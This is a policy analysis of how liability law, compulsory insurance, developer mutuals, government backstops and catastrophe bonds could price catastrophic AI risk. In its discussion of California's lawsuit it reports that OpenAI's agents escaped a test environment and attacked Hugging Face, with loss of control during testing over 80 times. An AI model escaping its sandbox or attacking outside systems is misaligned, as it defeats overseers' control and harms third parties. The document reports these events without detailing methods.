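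The Future of Life Institute's model bill, published in July 2026, comes closest to exclusive liability. It would make frontier developers strictly liable, without requiring victims to prove a defect. It would exempt end users and the companies that deploy the models, and void contracts that make them cover the developer's losses. The bill applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and to events that kill at least 100 people, seriously injure at least 500, significantly disrupt critical infrastructure or do at least $1 billion of property damage. But strict liability would apply only when the harm was catastrophic, which is when a developer is least likely to be able to pay. A near miss below the thresholds would fall under existing law.

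California's suit against OpenAI, filed on November 16, 2026, concerns a near miss of this kind. In July, OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Attorney General of California's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", on the grounds that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous but tested them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, the state argues that this was a public nuisance and wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified.

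Taking profits differs from charging for risk, because a company that earned nothing from a reckless test would have no profits to give up, however great the danger. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a developer expected 80 such cases for each unit of extinction risk, damages under Weil's principle would be about $43 million a case, which a large developer could easily pay. But people can sue for damages only if they have suffered harm, so the developer would pay nothing for incidents that hurt nobody.

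The European Union has dropped its main attempt to make AI liability claims easier to prove. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. *Legal framework for AI agent liability remains undefined* notes that a separate directive on defective products, which member states must implement by December 9, 2026, makes producers strictly liable for defective software and AI. Victims must generally still show that the product was defective, which the Future of Life Institute's bill would not require.

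## Compulsory insurance and when it makes firms safer

Compulsory insurance turns the distant threat of a large lawsuit into a yearly bill. The developer in the earlier example is worth $100 billion and has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $300 billion of harm. Without insurance, it expects to lose $100 million a year, so a safeguard that halves the risk is worth $50 million a year to it. If the law made it insure against the full $300 billion, an insurer would charge at least $300 million a year, and halving the risk would cut the premium by $150 million. The developer would then buy a safeguard costing $100 million a year that it would otherwise reject.

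The law has to require this cover because a company gains little by insuring against damages it could never pay. But no insurer could sell a $300 billion policy. Weil put the maximum at roughly $10 billion. With a policy of that size, the developer would have $100 billion at stake and the insurer $10 billion, so halving the risk would be worth $55 million, barely more than before.

### Why insurance needs liability behind it

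A liability insurer pays only what its client legally owes. If lawmakers shielded developers from lawsuits, compulsory insurance would cost almost nothing, however dangerous the models were. In comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, Weil and Arnold (2025) objected that the draft treated insurance as a substitute for liability. If a law protected any developer that published a safety report, publishing one would cut the developer's premium to nearly zero, and making its models safer would cut it no further.

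Where the law assigns liability, insurers have a reason to find out which precautions work. Nearly every American state requires car owners to carry liability insurance, and car insurers fund an institute that rates how well cars avoid hitting pedestrians. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* argues that compulsory insurance would likewise mean that someone loses money when a safety rating is wrong.

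### When insurers do more good than harm

*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) offers a framework for judging whether insurers' efforts to prevent losses outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates.

Suppose a developer should spend $100 million a year on safeguards but spends only $40 million because of competition and its limited assets. Once insured, it cuts this to $30 million. If the insurer's conditions then add $35 million, the developer spends $65 million, and insurance has made it safer. If they add only $5 million, it spends $35 million, and the public would have been better off without the policy. Insurers can do the most good where companies start furthest below the right level of care.

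Trout thinks frontier developers start out taking far too little care, and not only because a catastrophe could bankrupt them. They are racing for a market that may support only a few companies. Each pays the full cost of its safety research, while competitors get much of the benefit. An accident like the one at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979 would hurt the whole industry's reputation, yet each company would rather let the others pay to prevent it. Founders of young companies also tend to be overconfident. Established insurers don't share most of these problems, and regulators make them hold capital against rare losses.

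The framework distinguishes harm to customers from harm to strangers. Customers can refuse to buy a product they think is dangerous, so the market already encourages some care. Strangers have no such influence, and people are worst at judging rare disasters, so Trout expects insurers to help most with catastrophes that harm strangers. Studies of pollution insurance fit this pattern. Cover for frequent, minor pollution sometimes made companies more careless or only slightly more careful, while cover for oil spills and leaking storage tanks appears to have reduced harm.

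How much of this potential insurers achieve depends on the risk, the client, the insurer and the market:

- Insurers find it hardest to reduce harms that appear decades later, as with asbestos, because the careless company may no longer exist when the claims arrive.
- Large corporate clients get more attention than small ones. People in the industry told Trout that policies above about $100 million get a disproportionate share of it.
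- Specialist insurers know their clients' business better, and a mutual insurer, which its policyholders own, has the best record of preventing losses.
- An insurer with many competitors may hesitate to invest in safety, because a rival can wait until the client is safer and then offer it a lower premium. A monopoly insurer keeps the benefit.

Negligence law judges care largely by common practice, so an insurer with a monopoly on covering developers could keep claims down by keeping that practice undemanding. It would also have little reason to fund research that raised the standard. Under strict liability, lax practice would not keep claims down, because developers are liable however much care they took.

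### Two ways to write the mandate

Trout uses the framework to compare a badly designed mandate with a better one.

| | Broad and shallow | Narrow and deep |
|---|---|---|
| Who must insure | Many developers and companies that use their models | A few developers at the frontier |
| Harms covered | Many, mostly small and frequent | Named catastrophes |
| Minimum cover | About $100m | $2bn or more |
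| Can insurers exclude catastrophes? | Yes | No |
| Can a developer use its own captive insurer? | Yes | No |
| Likely result | Several insurers compete and watch for claims | One specialist insurer studies the risk in advance |

Under the broad mandate, general insurers would sell small policies cheaply to win customers and collect data, and would exclude pandemics and attacks on infrastructure. The largest developers would use captives, subsidiaries that insure only their parent company. Google and Microsoft already have captives. A captive's payout comes from its parent's own money, so no outsider has a reason to question the parent's optimism.

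The narrow mandate would require cover that the market doesn't sell. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few to offer a few hundred million dollars of cover, at a yearly premium of 6% to 10% of the maximum payout, and doesn't expect the market to supply much more than $500 million. A government could respond by encouraging developers to form a mutual and by threatening to make insurers set up a joint underwriting association, a pool in which many insurers share a risk that none wants alone. Trout prefers the mutual because it would return any surplus to its members and should invest more in safety.

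Even the narrow mandate puts little extra money at stake. One risk unit adds $2 billion × 1/1,000,000 = $2,000 to the expected payout on a $2 billion policy, compared with the $20 million charge per unit in the earlier example. For a developer worth $100 billion, the policy adds 2% to what it and its insurer could lose in a $300 billion catastrophe. If insurers charged 6% to 10% of the coverage, the developer would pay $120 million to $200 million a year, which might slow it down a little. But nearly all of that premium would reflect the insurer's uncertainty and would not fall much when the developer removed a unit of risk. The mandate would therefore have to work mainly through the insurer's inspections and its power to refuse cover.

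### How nuclear power companies insure

Insurers have exercised that power over nuclear plants for decades. In the 1950s American power companies largely refused to build reactors because they couldn't get affordable insurance. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price-Anderson Act, which made insurance compulsory and limited the industry's liability. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes the current arrangement.

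| Layer | Who pays | Most it can pay for one accident |
|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurer of the site | $500m |
| Industry payments | Owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158m per reactor | $15.0bn |
| Surcharge of 5% | The same owners | About $0.8bn |
| Anything more | Congress decides | No set amount |

After a severe release of radiation, the reactor's owner must give up most of its legal defences, so victims don't have to prove carelessness. Owners pay their share of the industry layer only after an accident, and no more than $24.7 million a year per reactor. Paying the full $158 million at that rate takes more than six years, so victims may have to wait for some of their money.

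The scheme has never used its second layer. After Three Mile Island, insurance adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* puts total payments for claims and legal costs at about $71 million, well within the $140 million of private cover available at the time.

Critics regard the limit on liability as a subsidy. The Fukushima disaster in Japan, which involved three reactors, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public, according to media reports. The Congressional Research Service calculates that the American industry would owe at most $47.8 billion for a similar accident. The industry layer also does little to reward safety, because owners pay the same amount for every reactor. In an accident that used up both main layers, the owners of the failed reactor and of the safest reactor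 in the country would each pay $158 million towards $15.5 billion of damage, about 1%, although the failed reactor's owner would also lose the plant.

Any reward for safety has to come from the private layer. Only American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of ordinary insurance companies, sells this cover. Its premiums average about $1.5 million a year per site, or 0.3% of the maximum payout. For AI, insurers might want 6% to 10% of the maximum payout, which is at least 20 times as high a rate.

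The pool employs nuclear engineers who inspect each plant, recommend changes and give it an Engineering Rating Factor, which can add a surcharge to the premium. These ratings tend to agree with the findings of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the industry's own inspectorate. American Nuclear Insurers' *Engineering for Safety* describes the pool's inspections as independent of those two bodies' but meant to supplement them. Serious safety incidents at American plants have fallen by more than 90%, and Trout gives insurers much of the credit. But because the two other bodies inspect the same reactors, nobody can say how much of the improvement is due to insurers. The surcharge itself can't have been a strong incentive, since even doubling the average premium would cost a site only another $1.5 million a year.

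The insurers seem to have judged the danger well. A 1981 study inferred from their premiums that they expected one serious incident in about 400 reactor-years (years of operation by a single reactor). A 1975 government report had estimated one in 20,000. A 1992 review of actual events found the insurers' estimate more accurate. That may be partly because insurers add a margin for costs and uncertainty to their premiums. Their confidence is still limited, since the most they will pay for one site is, after inflation, not much higher than in 1957.

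Nuclear companies also have a mutual, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), founded in 1980. After Three Mile Island, regulators required owners to carry at least $1.06 billion of insurance per site to stabilise and clean up their own plants, and only NEIL now sells this cover. It employs engineers to prevent losses. According to InsuranceNewsNet, NEIL can demand ten times a member's yearly premium if its funds run short, and it requires members to have a good credit rating or provide collateral so that they can pay. It has never made that demand. NEIL covers damage to its members' own property, which they already have good reason to protect. American Nuclear Insurers, which reactor owners don't control, covers harm to strangers, the main concern with AI.

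### A few developers instead of 95 reactors

An insurer could not rely on spreading the risk among only a few frontier developers. A nuclear-style scheme that charged each of five developers $3 billion after an accident would raise $15 billion. Large developers could afford the charge, but the total would cover only 5% of a $300 billion catastrophe. If all five used the same faulty software, they could also fail together, leaving no unaffected developer to pay. Trout accepts that pooling works poorly for such risks and expects the benefit of insurance to come from the insurer's efforts to protect its own money.

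Having few clients also makes it hard for an insurer to discover that it has misjudged a risk. At one serious incident per 400 reactor-years, a fleet of 95 reactors would have one about every four years, so an insurer that expected one per 20,000 reactor-years would soon notice its error. Five AI developers that each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe per year would cause one only about every 200 years.

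Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, replies that data on AI is easier to get than data on early reactors was, because testers can cheaply attack a working AI system but would not try to melt down a working reactor. Such tests help an insurer learn how often a safeguard fails. They are much less useful for estimating how often such a failure would become a catastrophe, which was the step missing from the earlier attempts to measure risk.

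The US government requires insurers to estimate the cost of hypothetical terrorist attacks, and Carpenter (2026), in *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster to Estimate Its Costs*, calls for the same exercise for the most severe AI risks. Insurers have priced dangers they knew about much better than dangers they had never considered. Before September 11, 2001, they usually covered terrorism in commercial policies without charging extra for it. The exercise would at least make insurers consider AI catastrophes, though it would produce better estimates of the damage than of the probability.

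A more serious difference is that AI changes faster. A developer may replace its best model several times during a one-year policy, whereas a reactor changes little between inspections. Cyber insurers had a similar problem when they relied on clients' answers to long yearly questionnaires, and some now scan clients' systems continuously for weaknesses. An AI insurer would need the same kind of access. It would also need the right to suspend cover before a risky training run or release, because otherwise it would have to cover dangers it learned about only after selling the policy.

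### A mutual owned by rivals

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Trout, Kvist and Dattani, September 2026) proposes that frontier developers insure one another through a mutual that would enforce safety standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool safety research. The idea goes back to the fire mutual that Benjamin Franklin founded in Philadelphia in 1752, which encouraged people to build in brick.

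All three work for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that stands to gain if AI insurance grows. Fortune (2025) describes its business as cover for much smaller failures, such as an AI sales agent exposing customers' personal data, with better terms for systems that pass the company's audit. Trout says that the research for the 2025 paper predates the job and that the company did not pay for it. Others have proposed similar ideas. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a blueprint for AI insurance from the research centre GovAI, lists a developers' mutual, catastrophe bonds and government backstops as possible tools for catastrophic risk. Stetler (2025), in *Reinsuring AI*, prefers compulsory private insurance, an industry pool for smaller, recurring losses, and federal cover for extreme losses.

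A mutual insurer is attractive because its members already employ most of the people who understand the technology. Developers could lend it engineers, as nuclear companies have done for their industry's safety programmes. Members would also have a reason to monitor one another, as under Friedman's plan for shared liability. The Oxford Law Blogs (2025) support that plan by pointing out that many of the largest American law firms insure through mutuals despite competing for clients.

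But AI developers might have to show one another their most valuable secrets, which law firms don't have to do. Trout argues that a mutual would be independent enough because no single member would control its board. That protects against one reckless member, but it helps less if all the members want lower premiums and faster releases, which is likely in a race. The members might also set standards that suit themselves and burden newcomers. Federal law exempts insurers from much of antitrust law, though not from the ban on boycotts, so the mutual could not arbitrarily refuse a competitor. A government would probably have to approve its standards and appoint some of its directors.

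If five developers each paid $200 million a year in premiums, and the mutual could demand ten times that after a disaster, as NEIL can, it would raise only $10 billion. A developer with heavy spending and a poor credit rating would have to post its $2 billion share as collateral in advance, which might restrain it more than the premium would.

### The sceptics' case

Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) draw on lessons from cybersecurity and doubt that insurers will price AI cover in a way that makes developers safer. Cyber insurers have struggled to tell which clients are secure, partly because attackers keep changing their methods. Premiums depend heavily on easily checked facts such as a client's size and industry. If AI insurers did the same, premiums would work like a tax on revenue, and a developer would save nothing by adding a safeguard.

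Insurers can also reduce claims without reducing harm. After some cyberattacks, insurers have provided lawyers who stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the client, because the findings could become evidence of negligence. The client then didn't learn how to prevent the next attack. Insurers that cover employers against discrimination claims have focused on teaching employers how to avoid being sued.

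Abraham and Schwarcz made a more general case in *The Limits of Regulation by Insurance* (2022), the source of the point that a competitor can take over a client that another insurer has made safer. They also question the deductible, a standard remedy for moral hazard in which the client pays part of a loss itself. They argue that a deductible makes clients careful only because that part of the loss is uninsured, so insurers deserve no credit for it. Trout replies that even a small deductible can have a disproportionate effect on behaviour.

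Trout points out that a government agency would face the same difficulty with pricing, and that insurers can demand precautions even when they can't price them. Cyber insurers, for example, now commonly require clients to use a second proof of identity at login. Even crude premiums can discourage companies from doing too much of a dangerous activity, because premiums rise with its scale. Trout also argues that cyber insurers have judged their total losses well. In 2017 the NotPetya attack caused about $3 billion of insured losses, yet claims for the year came to 32.4% of premiums. Losses jumped in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes to the pandemic, and later returned to normal.

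This record shows that insurers charged enough, but not that their clients became safer. NotPetya caused roughly $10 billion of damage in total, and the policies did not cover most of it. Trout acknowledges that exclusions and low coverage limits contributed to the insurers' profits, and that good overall results are weak evidence of how well insurers priced individual clients' policies.

The two sides are closer on the role of lawyers. Trout agrees that insurers sometimes help clients hide evidence, and recommends compulsory disclosure and strict liability so that firms gain less by hiding carelessness. The precedent is workers' compensation. In the 1910s, American states made employers pay for workplace injuries regardless of fault. Insurers then sent in safety engineers, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, though better machinery must have contributed too.

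Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialist insurers can reduce losses, and Trout accepts that a broad mandate would do little. They still disagree about whether a specialist could judge frontier AI well enough to know what to require of the firms it insures. Until a specialist has tried, lawmakers would be unwise to let a mandate replace public inspection. Trout shares the worry that governments might leave the work to insurers and never develop their own expertise.

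### A price for dangerous virus research

Before most of this debate about AI, Farquhar, Cotton-Barratt and Snyder-Beattie proposed pricing the catastrophic risk from gain-of-function research in *Pricing Externalities to Balance Public Risks and Benefits of Research* (2017). In this research, laboratories alter viruses to learn what would make them more infectious or more deadly. The work may help the world prepare for a pandemic, but an accident could start one. The proposal would add the expected harm to the cost of each research grant, either by requiring laboratories to buy liability insurance, which leaves the market to estimate the risk, or by charging a fee based on an expert assessment.

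Suppose a $2 million project has a one-in-100,000 chance of starting a pandemic that causes $1 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $10 million, so the funder should treat it as a $12 million project. If the same team could learn nearly as much from a weaker strain with a tenth of the risk, that version would cost $3 million, and most funders would choose it. Nobody has to put a money value on the scientific benefits, because funders already compare projects by merit and cost.

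Unlike the experts who set a fee, an insurer loses its own money if it underestimates the risk. But a fee can cover harms too large to insure, because nobody has to hold $1 trillion in reserve. An AI regulator could use both. In the $300 billion example, the developer would count its own possible loss as a cost of $100 million a year, and $10 billion of insurance would add a premium of at least $10 million. A fee of $190 million a year would cover the remaining expected harm, provided that the fee fell whenever the developer reduced the risk.

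## Which AI catastrophes insurers can cover

A law can make developers buy insurance only if somebody is able to sell it. A risk is insurable if private companies can put a price on it, hold enough money to pay the claims, and still find customers at that price. In 1982 Baruch Berliner, an actuary at the reinsurer Swiss Re (a reinsurer insures other insurers), published a set of criteria for judging this, which the industry still uses. Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, condense them to six conditions:

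1. The loss happens by chance.
2. The insurer can estimate how likely it is and how much it would cost.
3. Losses are independent, so one client's claim does not make another's more likely.
4. There is a limit to how large the loss can be.
5. Some premium is high enough for the insurer and low enough for the client.
6. The client does not cause the loss on purpose, or become careless because it has cover.

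The table applies these conditions to four cases. The scores for the chatbot and the shared model fault come from Leung and colleagues. The other two columns apply their method to disasters they did not study.

| Condition | Chatbot's bad advice | Model fault at thousands of firms | AI-assisted pandemic | Extinction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Possible to estimate | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |
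| Independent losses | Yes | No | No | No |
| Limited size | Yes | No | No | No |
| Workable premium | Yes | No | No | No |
| No intent or moral hazard | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Who could pay | Insurers | Insurers, up to a point | Mostly governments | Nobody |

### From a bad refund to a pandemic

Air Canada's chatbot invented a refund policy, and the airline had to pay 812 Canadian dollars. Insurers can cover errors like this because different firms make them at different times and an insurance policy can cap each claim. Several insurers already sell this cover.

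The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, reached a harsher verdict, according to CSIS. It found that generative AI fails three of Berliner's original criteria outright, including those concerning the maximum possible loss and the insurer's ignorance of what its client is doing. The two assessments are compatible because the Geneva Association judged the whole technology, while Leung and colleagues judged one type of error.

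A fault in a shared model is harder to insure because it can cause many claims at once. Suppose an insurer covers 10,000 firms, each with a 1% chance a year of losing $1 million through an AI error. If the errors are independent, the insurer can expect about 100 claims a year and will almost never see more than 130. It needs $100 million to cover an average year and perhaps $30 million in reserve. If investors want 8% a year for putting that reserve at risk, each firm pays about $10,240 a year.

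Now suppose all 10,000 firms use the same model, which has a 1% chance each year of failing everywhere at once. The average loss is still $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. It needs $9.9 billion in reserve on top of its premiums for expected claims. At an 8% annual return on that reserve, each firm must pay about $89,000 for cover against an expected loss of $10,000, and few would buy it.

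The real market is close to this example. Three providers account for more than 80% of deployments, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. Geographical spread doesn't help either, because while an insurer can balance hurricanes in Florida against earthquakes in Japan, a faulty model fails in both places. Firms could reduce the danger by keeping a second provider's model ready, if they could actually switch to it.

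Some shared failures are small enough to insure. A faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike in 2024 caused between $400 million and $1.5 billion of insured losses, and Trout cites early reports that premiums did not rise much afterwards. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that private insurers could absorb a catastrophe in the low tens of billions of dollars, with some strain.

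An AI-assisted pandemic would cause losses far beyond what private insurers could pay. Covid's direct health losses in the United States alone exceeded $10 trillion, hundreds of times that amount. The pandemic would also be a deliberate attack, though probably not by the insured developer, and forecasters disagree widely about its probability. Money would still be useful afterwards because survivors would need care and income, and a government could tax and borrow for decades to fund some of this.

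Insurers cannot cover human extinction, however much capital they hold, because nobody would be left to make a claim or pay it. An insurer could sell such a policy cheaply, since it would never have to pay out, but the policy would be worthless to the buyer. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* accepts that no institution can insure against extinction, but suggests that covering lesser disasters with similar causes may help to control the risk of it. The limits of insurance do not settle whether a government can charge for that risk.

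### What insurers were selling in late 2026

Insurers wrote most business policies before companies used AI agents, so the policies neither name AI nor exclude it. The industry calls this silent cover. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was silent as of March 2026. Its lead author works for a company that sells explicit AI cover, but the reinsurance broker Lockton Re also found that general liability insurers do not model or price AI risks.

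Silent cover doesn't reward clients for safety, because a firm that lets an AI agent move money pays the same premium as one that doesn't. The firm also can't be sure that the policy will pay. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, security officers were advised to check how their policies define a "user", because a definition limited to employees and contractors might leave out a rogue agent. *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reports a warning that silent wording could lead to disputes across several kinds of policy. Cyber insurers have begun to adapt their wording, according to *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (Rooprai and Saini, 2026).

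More than 60 American property and casualty insurance groups have filed to exclude AI from their policies, mostly with standard wording that became available in January 2026. By April, state regulators had approved more than 80% of such requests from subsidiaries of large insurers. The insurer W. R. Berkley proposed to bar claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI, so a client could lose its cover because of an accusation alone. Verisk, which publishes the standard wording, confirmed in July that it was drafting exclusions for AI agents.

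Not every insurer that files for an exclusion will use it. AIG has said it has no current plans to do so. But exclusions were still spreading in November, and most clients had not checked their policies, according to *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026). The chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

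Exclusions give firms a reason to prevent AI losses, since they must pay for those losses themselves, at least up to the value of their assets. But if a loss exceeds a firm's assets, its victims are worse off than if the loss had been insured.

Insurers sell policies that explicitly cover AI risks, but most pay no more than $25 million to $50 million per client. Leung and colleagues compared 55 kinds of AI threat with 26 insurance products and exclusions. Where insurers had taken a visible position, 53% of the entries were claims of cover, 27% were silent and 20% were exclusions. The 53% figure is probably too high, because the study relied on public descriptions rather than signed contracts. No product in the study covered the combined losses of many firms when one model fails.

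The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey argued in May 2026 that worries about AI's insurability would prove exaggerated or unwarranted, since existing policies already pay some claims and a specialist market should develop as it did for cyberattacks. Their argument is plausible for chatbot errors. But the cyber market took about 20 years to mature, and its growth is weak evidence that private insurers could ever pay for a pandemic.

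AI developers have little insurance compared with the harm they could do. In October 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had secured up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. At $10 million a life, that would compensate for 30 deaths. A year later, Anthropic warned in its stock market listing filing that a catastrophic AI incident could exceed what insurers can pay (Sellers 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*). *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig) adds that no single insurer may have enough capacity. Anthropic's insurance had not fully covered its $1.5 billion copyright settlement, a much more ordinary loss.

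OpenAI's standard business terms also limit its total liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If a faulty model harmed thousands of firms, those firms and their insurers would bear most of the losses, even though only the developer could have fixed the model.

### Can insurers price disasters they have rarely seen?

Trout examines insurers' record with cyberattacks, nuclear accidents, pandemics and terrorism. Cyber and nuclear insurers judged the risks fairly well but kept their maximum payouts low.

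Life insurers came through Covid fairly well. They knew that an epidemic would bring claims, they had models based on past epidemics, and European rules made them hold capital against a new one. Insurers that covered businesses for lost income did badly. They had not foreseen long lockdowns, and many thought their policies excluded pandemics until courts ruled otherwise. The jump in cyber losses mentioned earlier happened partly because criminals took advantage of the sudden move to remote work.

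These results fit the pattern that insurers price known dangers much better than ones they have never considered. By that standard, AI catastrophes should be easier to price than terrorism was in 2001, since insurers are already discussing them and changing their policies. But insurers could repeat the mistake they made with lost business income, because silent AI cover may require them to pay for a disaster they never meant to cover.

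An insurer that recognises a danger may not be able to pay for the losses. European rules require insurers to hold enough capital to survive a year's foreseeable losses with 99.5% confidence, which allows for failure about once in 200 years. The biosecurity experts mentioned earlier estimated that, before AI reached the level they were asked about, the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths was 0.3%, or about once in 333 years. An insurer could meet the rule and still be unable to pay after such an epidemic. Like a judgment-proof developer, it would then have a reason to underprice the risk, because it would keep the premiums in most years and could lose no more than its own capital.

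### Terrorism insurance after September 11

Insurers can discover a large risk in policies they have already sold, as they did with terrorism. Before 2001, American insurers did not charge extra for terrorism cover, even after attacks that cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The September 11 attacks caused about $80 billion of damage, of which insurers had to pay $32.5 billion, a record at the time.

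Insurers and reinsurers then excluded terrorism or charged far more for it. At O'Hare Airport in Chicago, the premium for each dollar of cover rose more than 275-fold. Many bank loans required borrowers to be insured, so the loss of cover halted major construction projects and grounded airliners, according to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*. The paper estimates the total cost of the attacks at about $150 billion in 2026 money, including lost output. Deaths and damaged property account for $56 billion of that. Public fear probably caused most of the rest, and the insurers' retreat made it worse.

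Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002, which requires insurers to offer terrorism cover and promises them federal help with large losses, known as a backstop. Under the law's 2019 renewal, each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20% of its previous year's premiums in the relevant kinds of insurance. The government then pays 80% of the insurer's remaining losses. It pays nothing unless the industry's losses exceed $200 million, and the scheme covers no more than $100 billion of losses a year.

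Suppose an insurer with $1 billion of premiums faces $2.2 billion of claims after an attack. It pays the first $200 million and a fifth of the remaining $2 billion, for a total of $600 million. The government pays the other $1.6 billion. If better security at its clients' buildings had reduced the damage by $100 million, the insurer would have saved only $20 million.

Insurers pay nothing in advance for this help. The government can recover some of its money after an attack through a surcharge on policyholders, but Trout points out that the rate is essentially flat, so those with safer buildings get no discount. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* calls the programme a straight subsidy.

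The programme achieved its main aim, because insurers returned to the market and accepted more risk than they otherwise would have. But Trout cites a 2011 study by Erwann Michel-Kerjan and Paul Raschky, which compared the American programme with similar ones in other rich countries and found signs of moral hazard among insurers. The problem could be worse for AI, because a developer decides how dangerous its own model is, whereas the owner of an office tower can do little to stop terrorists from planning an attack.

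A copy of the terrorism programme would also be too small for the worst cases, because the programme's $100 billion limit is 1% of Covid's direct health losses in the United States.

### How a free backstop hides the price of risk

Consider again the developer worth $100 billion that has a one-in-a-thousand chance each year of causing $300 billion of harm. Suppose it buys a $10 billion policy and the government promises to pay everything above that. The table shows what the developer would save each year by halving the risk, leaving out insurers' costs and profits.

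| Arrangement | Insurer's premium | Government's charge | Saved by halving the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| No insurance or backstop | $0 | $0 | $50m |
| $10bn policy and a free backstop | $10m | $0 | $5m |
| $10bn policy and a backstop at a flat fee | $10m | $290m | $5m |
| $10bn policy and a backstop priced by risk | $10m | $290m | $150m |

The free backstop gives the developer less reason to be careful than having no insurance would, because in a catastrophe the government pays and the developer keeps the $100 billion it would otherwise lose. A flat fee makes the developer pay the full expected cost of its present risk, which might persuade it not to operate, but only a charge that falls with the risk rewards it for becoming safer.

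Such a charge would in effect be a risk charge. Trout compares a well-designed backstop to a Pigouvian tax because it can make companies pay for harms that private insurers cannot cover. As with the fee on virus research, nobody would have to hold the full cost of a disaster in reserve. For a pandemic that cost $10 trillion, the government could charge $10 million for each risk unit and borrow most of the money if the pandemic happened.

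Charging would restore only part of the price signal, because the government would have to estimate each developer's risk. The federal flood insurance programme has had persistent trouble setting premiums and paying claims, even though floods are much more common than AI catastrophes. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* suggests that governments could help private insurers set prices by sharing summary scores from classified tests of AI models. The government could also use these scores to set its own charge. Trout suggests that prediction markets might help too, but says they need much more work.

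Even without a formal backstop, a government would probably help the victims of a large enough disaster and might rescue important companies, whatever it had said beforehand. Developers can count on some of that help now without paying for it. A formal backstop at least lets the government demand premiums and safety measures in return, and set how much developers and insurers must pay first.

CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a backstop for AI but phase it in after better data on losses become available. It prefers a layered design like the nuclear scheme's, with federal money covering losses above the industry's own layer. The law would have to define in advance which failures qualify and who certifies them. That would be harder for AI than for reactors, which sit in known places under one regulator, because a single AI model may run inside thousands of businesses. Unclear wording can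 lead to expensive disputes, as it did after the NotPetya cyberattack of 2017, when the drug company Merck and its insurers fought for years over whether a war exclusion applied to about $1.4 billion of losses.

If Congress promised developers a free backstop, they would immediately have less reason to spend money on safety, which could make a catastrophe more likely. CSIS argues that a backstop would cost nothing if the optimists are right and no catastrophe triggers it, but that is true only of government payouts.

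## Catastrophe bonds and the World Bank's pandemic bond

An insurer that cannot carry a large risk can sell it to investors, who have far more money than the insurance industry. A catastrophe bond pays them a high return, but they lose some or all of their money if a defined disaster happens. The market developed after Hurricane Andrew helped bankrupt many American insurers in 1992. By mid-2026 investors had $65.5 billion at risk in these bonds, according to *Optimal Catastrophe Bond Design and its Applications to Climate Change Risk* (Medina and Wei, 2026).

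### How the money moves

The sponsor is whoever wants protection, usually an insurer or a government. It sets up a special purpose vehicle, a separate company whose only business is the bond. Investors buy the bond from this company, which keeps their money in safe assets as collateral. The coupon they receive each year is the interest on the collateral plus a payment from the sponsor. If no disaster happens before the bond matures, the investors get their money back. If the event defined in the contract as the trigger occurs, some or all of the collateral goes to the sponsor.

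Suppose a $500 million bond has a 1% chance each year of losing everything. The expected loss is $5 million a year. If investors demand four times that, the sponsor pays them $20 million a year above the safe rate, a spread of 4%. Over a typical century, they would collect $2 billion and lose $500 million once. The $1.5 billion difference compensates them for risking a large loss all at once, and for the possibility that the true chance is higher than 1%.

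The sponsor pays this much partly because the bond's collateral is set aside from the start, whereas a reinsurer might go bankrupt after a major disaster and leave its clients unpaid. But full collateral is expensive. In the earlier example of 10,000 firms with independent AI errors, an insurer needed about $130 million to back $10 billion of policies, while a bond offering the same cover would need the full $10 billion.

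### Reading a probability from the spread

Investors lose money if they underestimate the risk, so a bond's spread is a useful check on official estimates. If they expect to make a profit, a 4% spread means they put the yearly chance of total loss below 4%. A closer estimate depends on the ratio of the spread to the expected loss. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, AI Frontiers, 2026) gives a historical range of roughly two to five for this ratio. A 4% spread could therefore reflect any probability from 0.8% to 2%, or 8,000 to 20,000 risk units.

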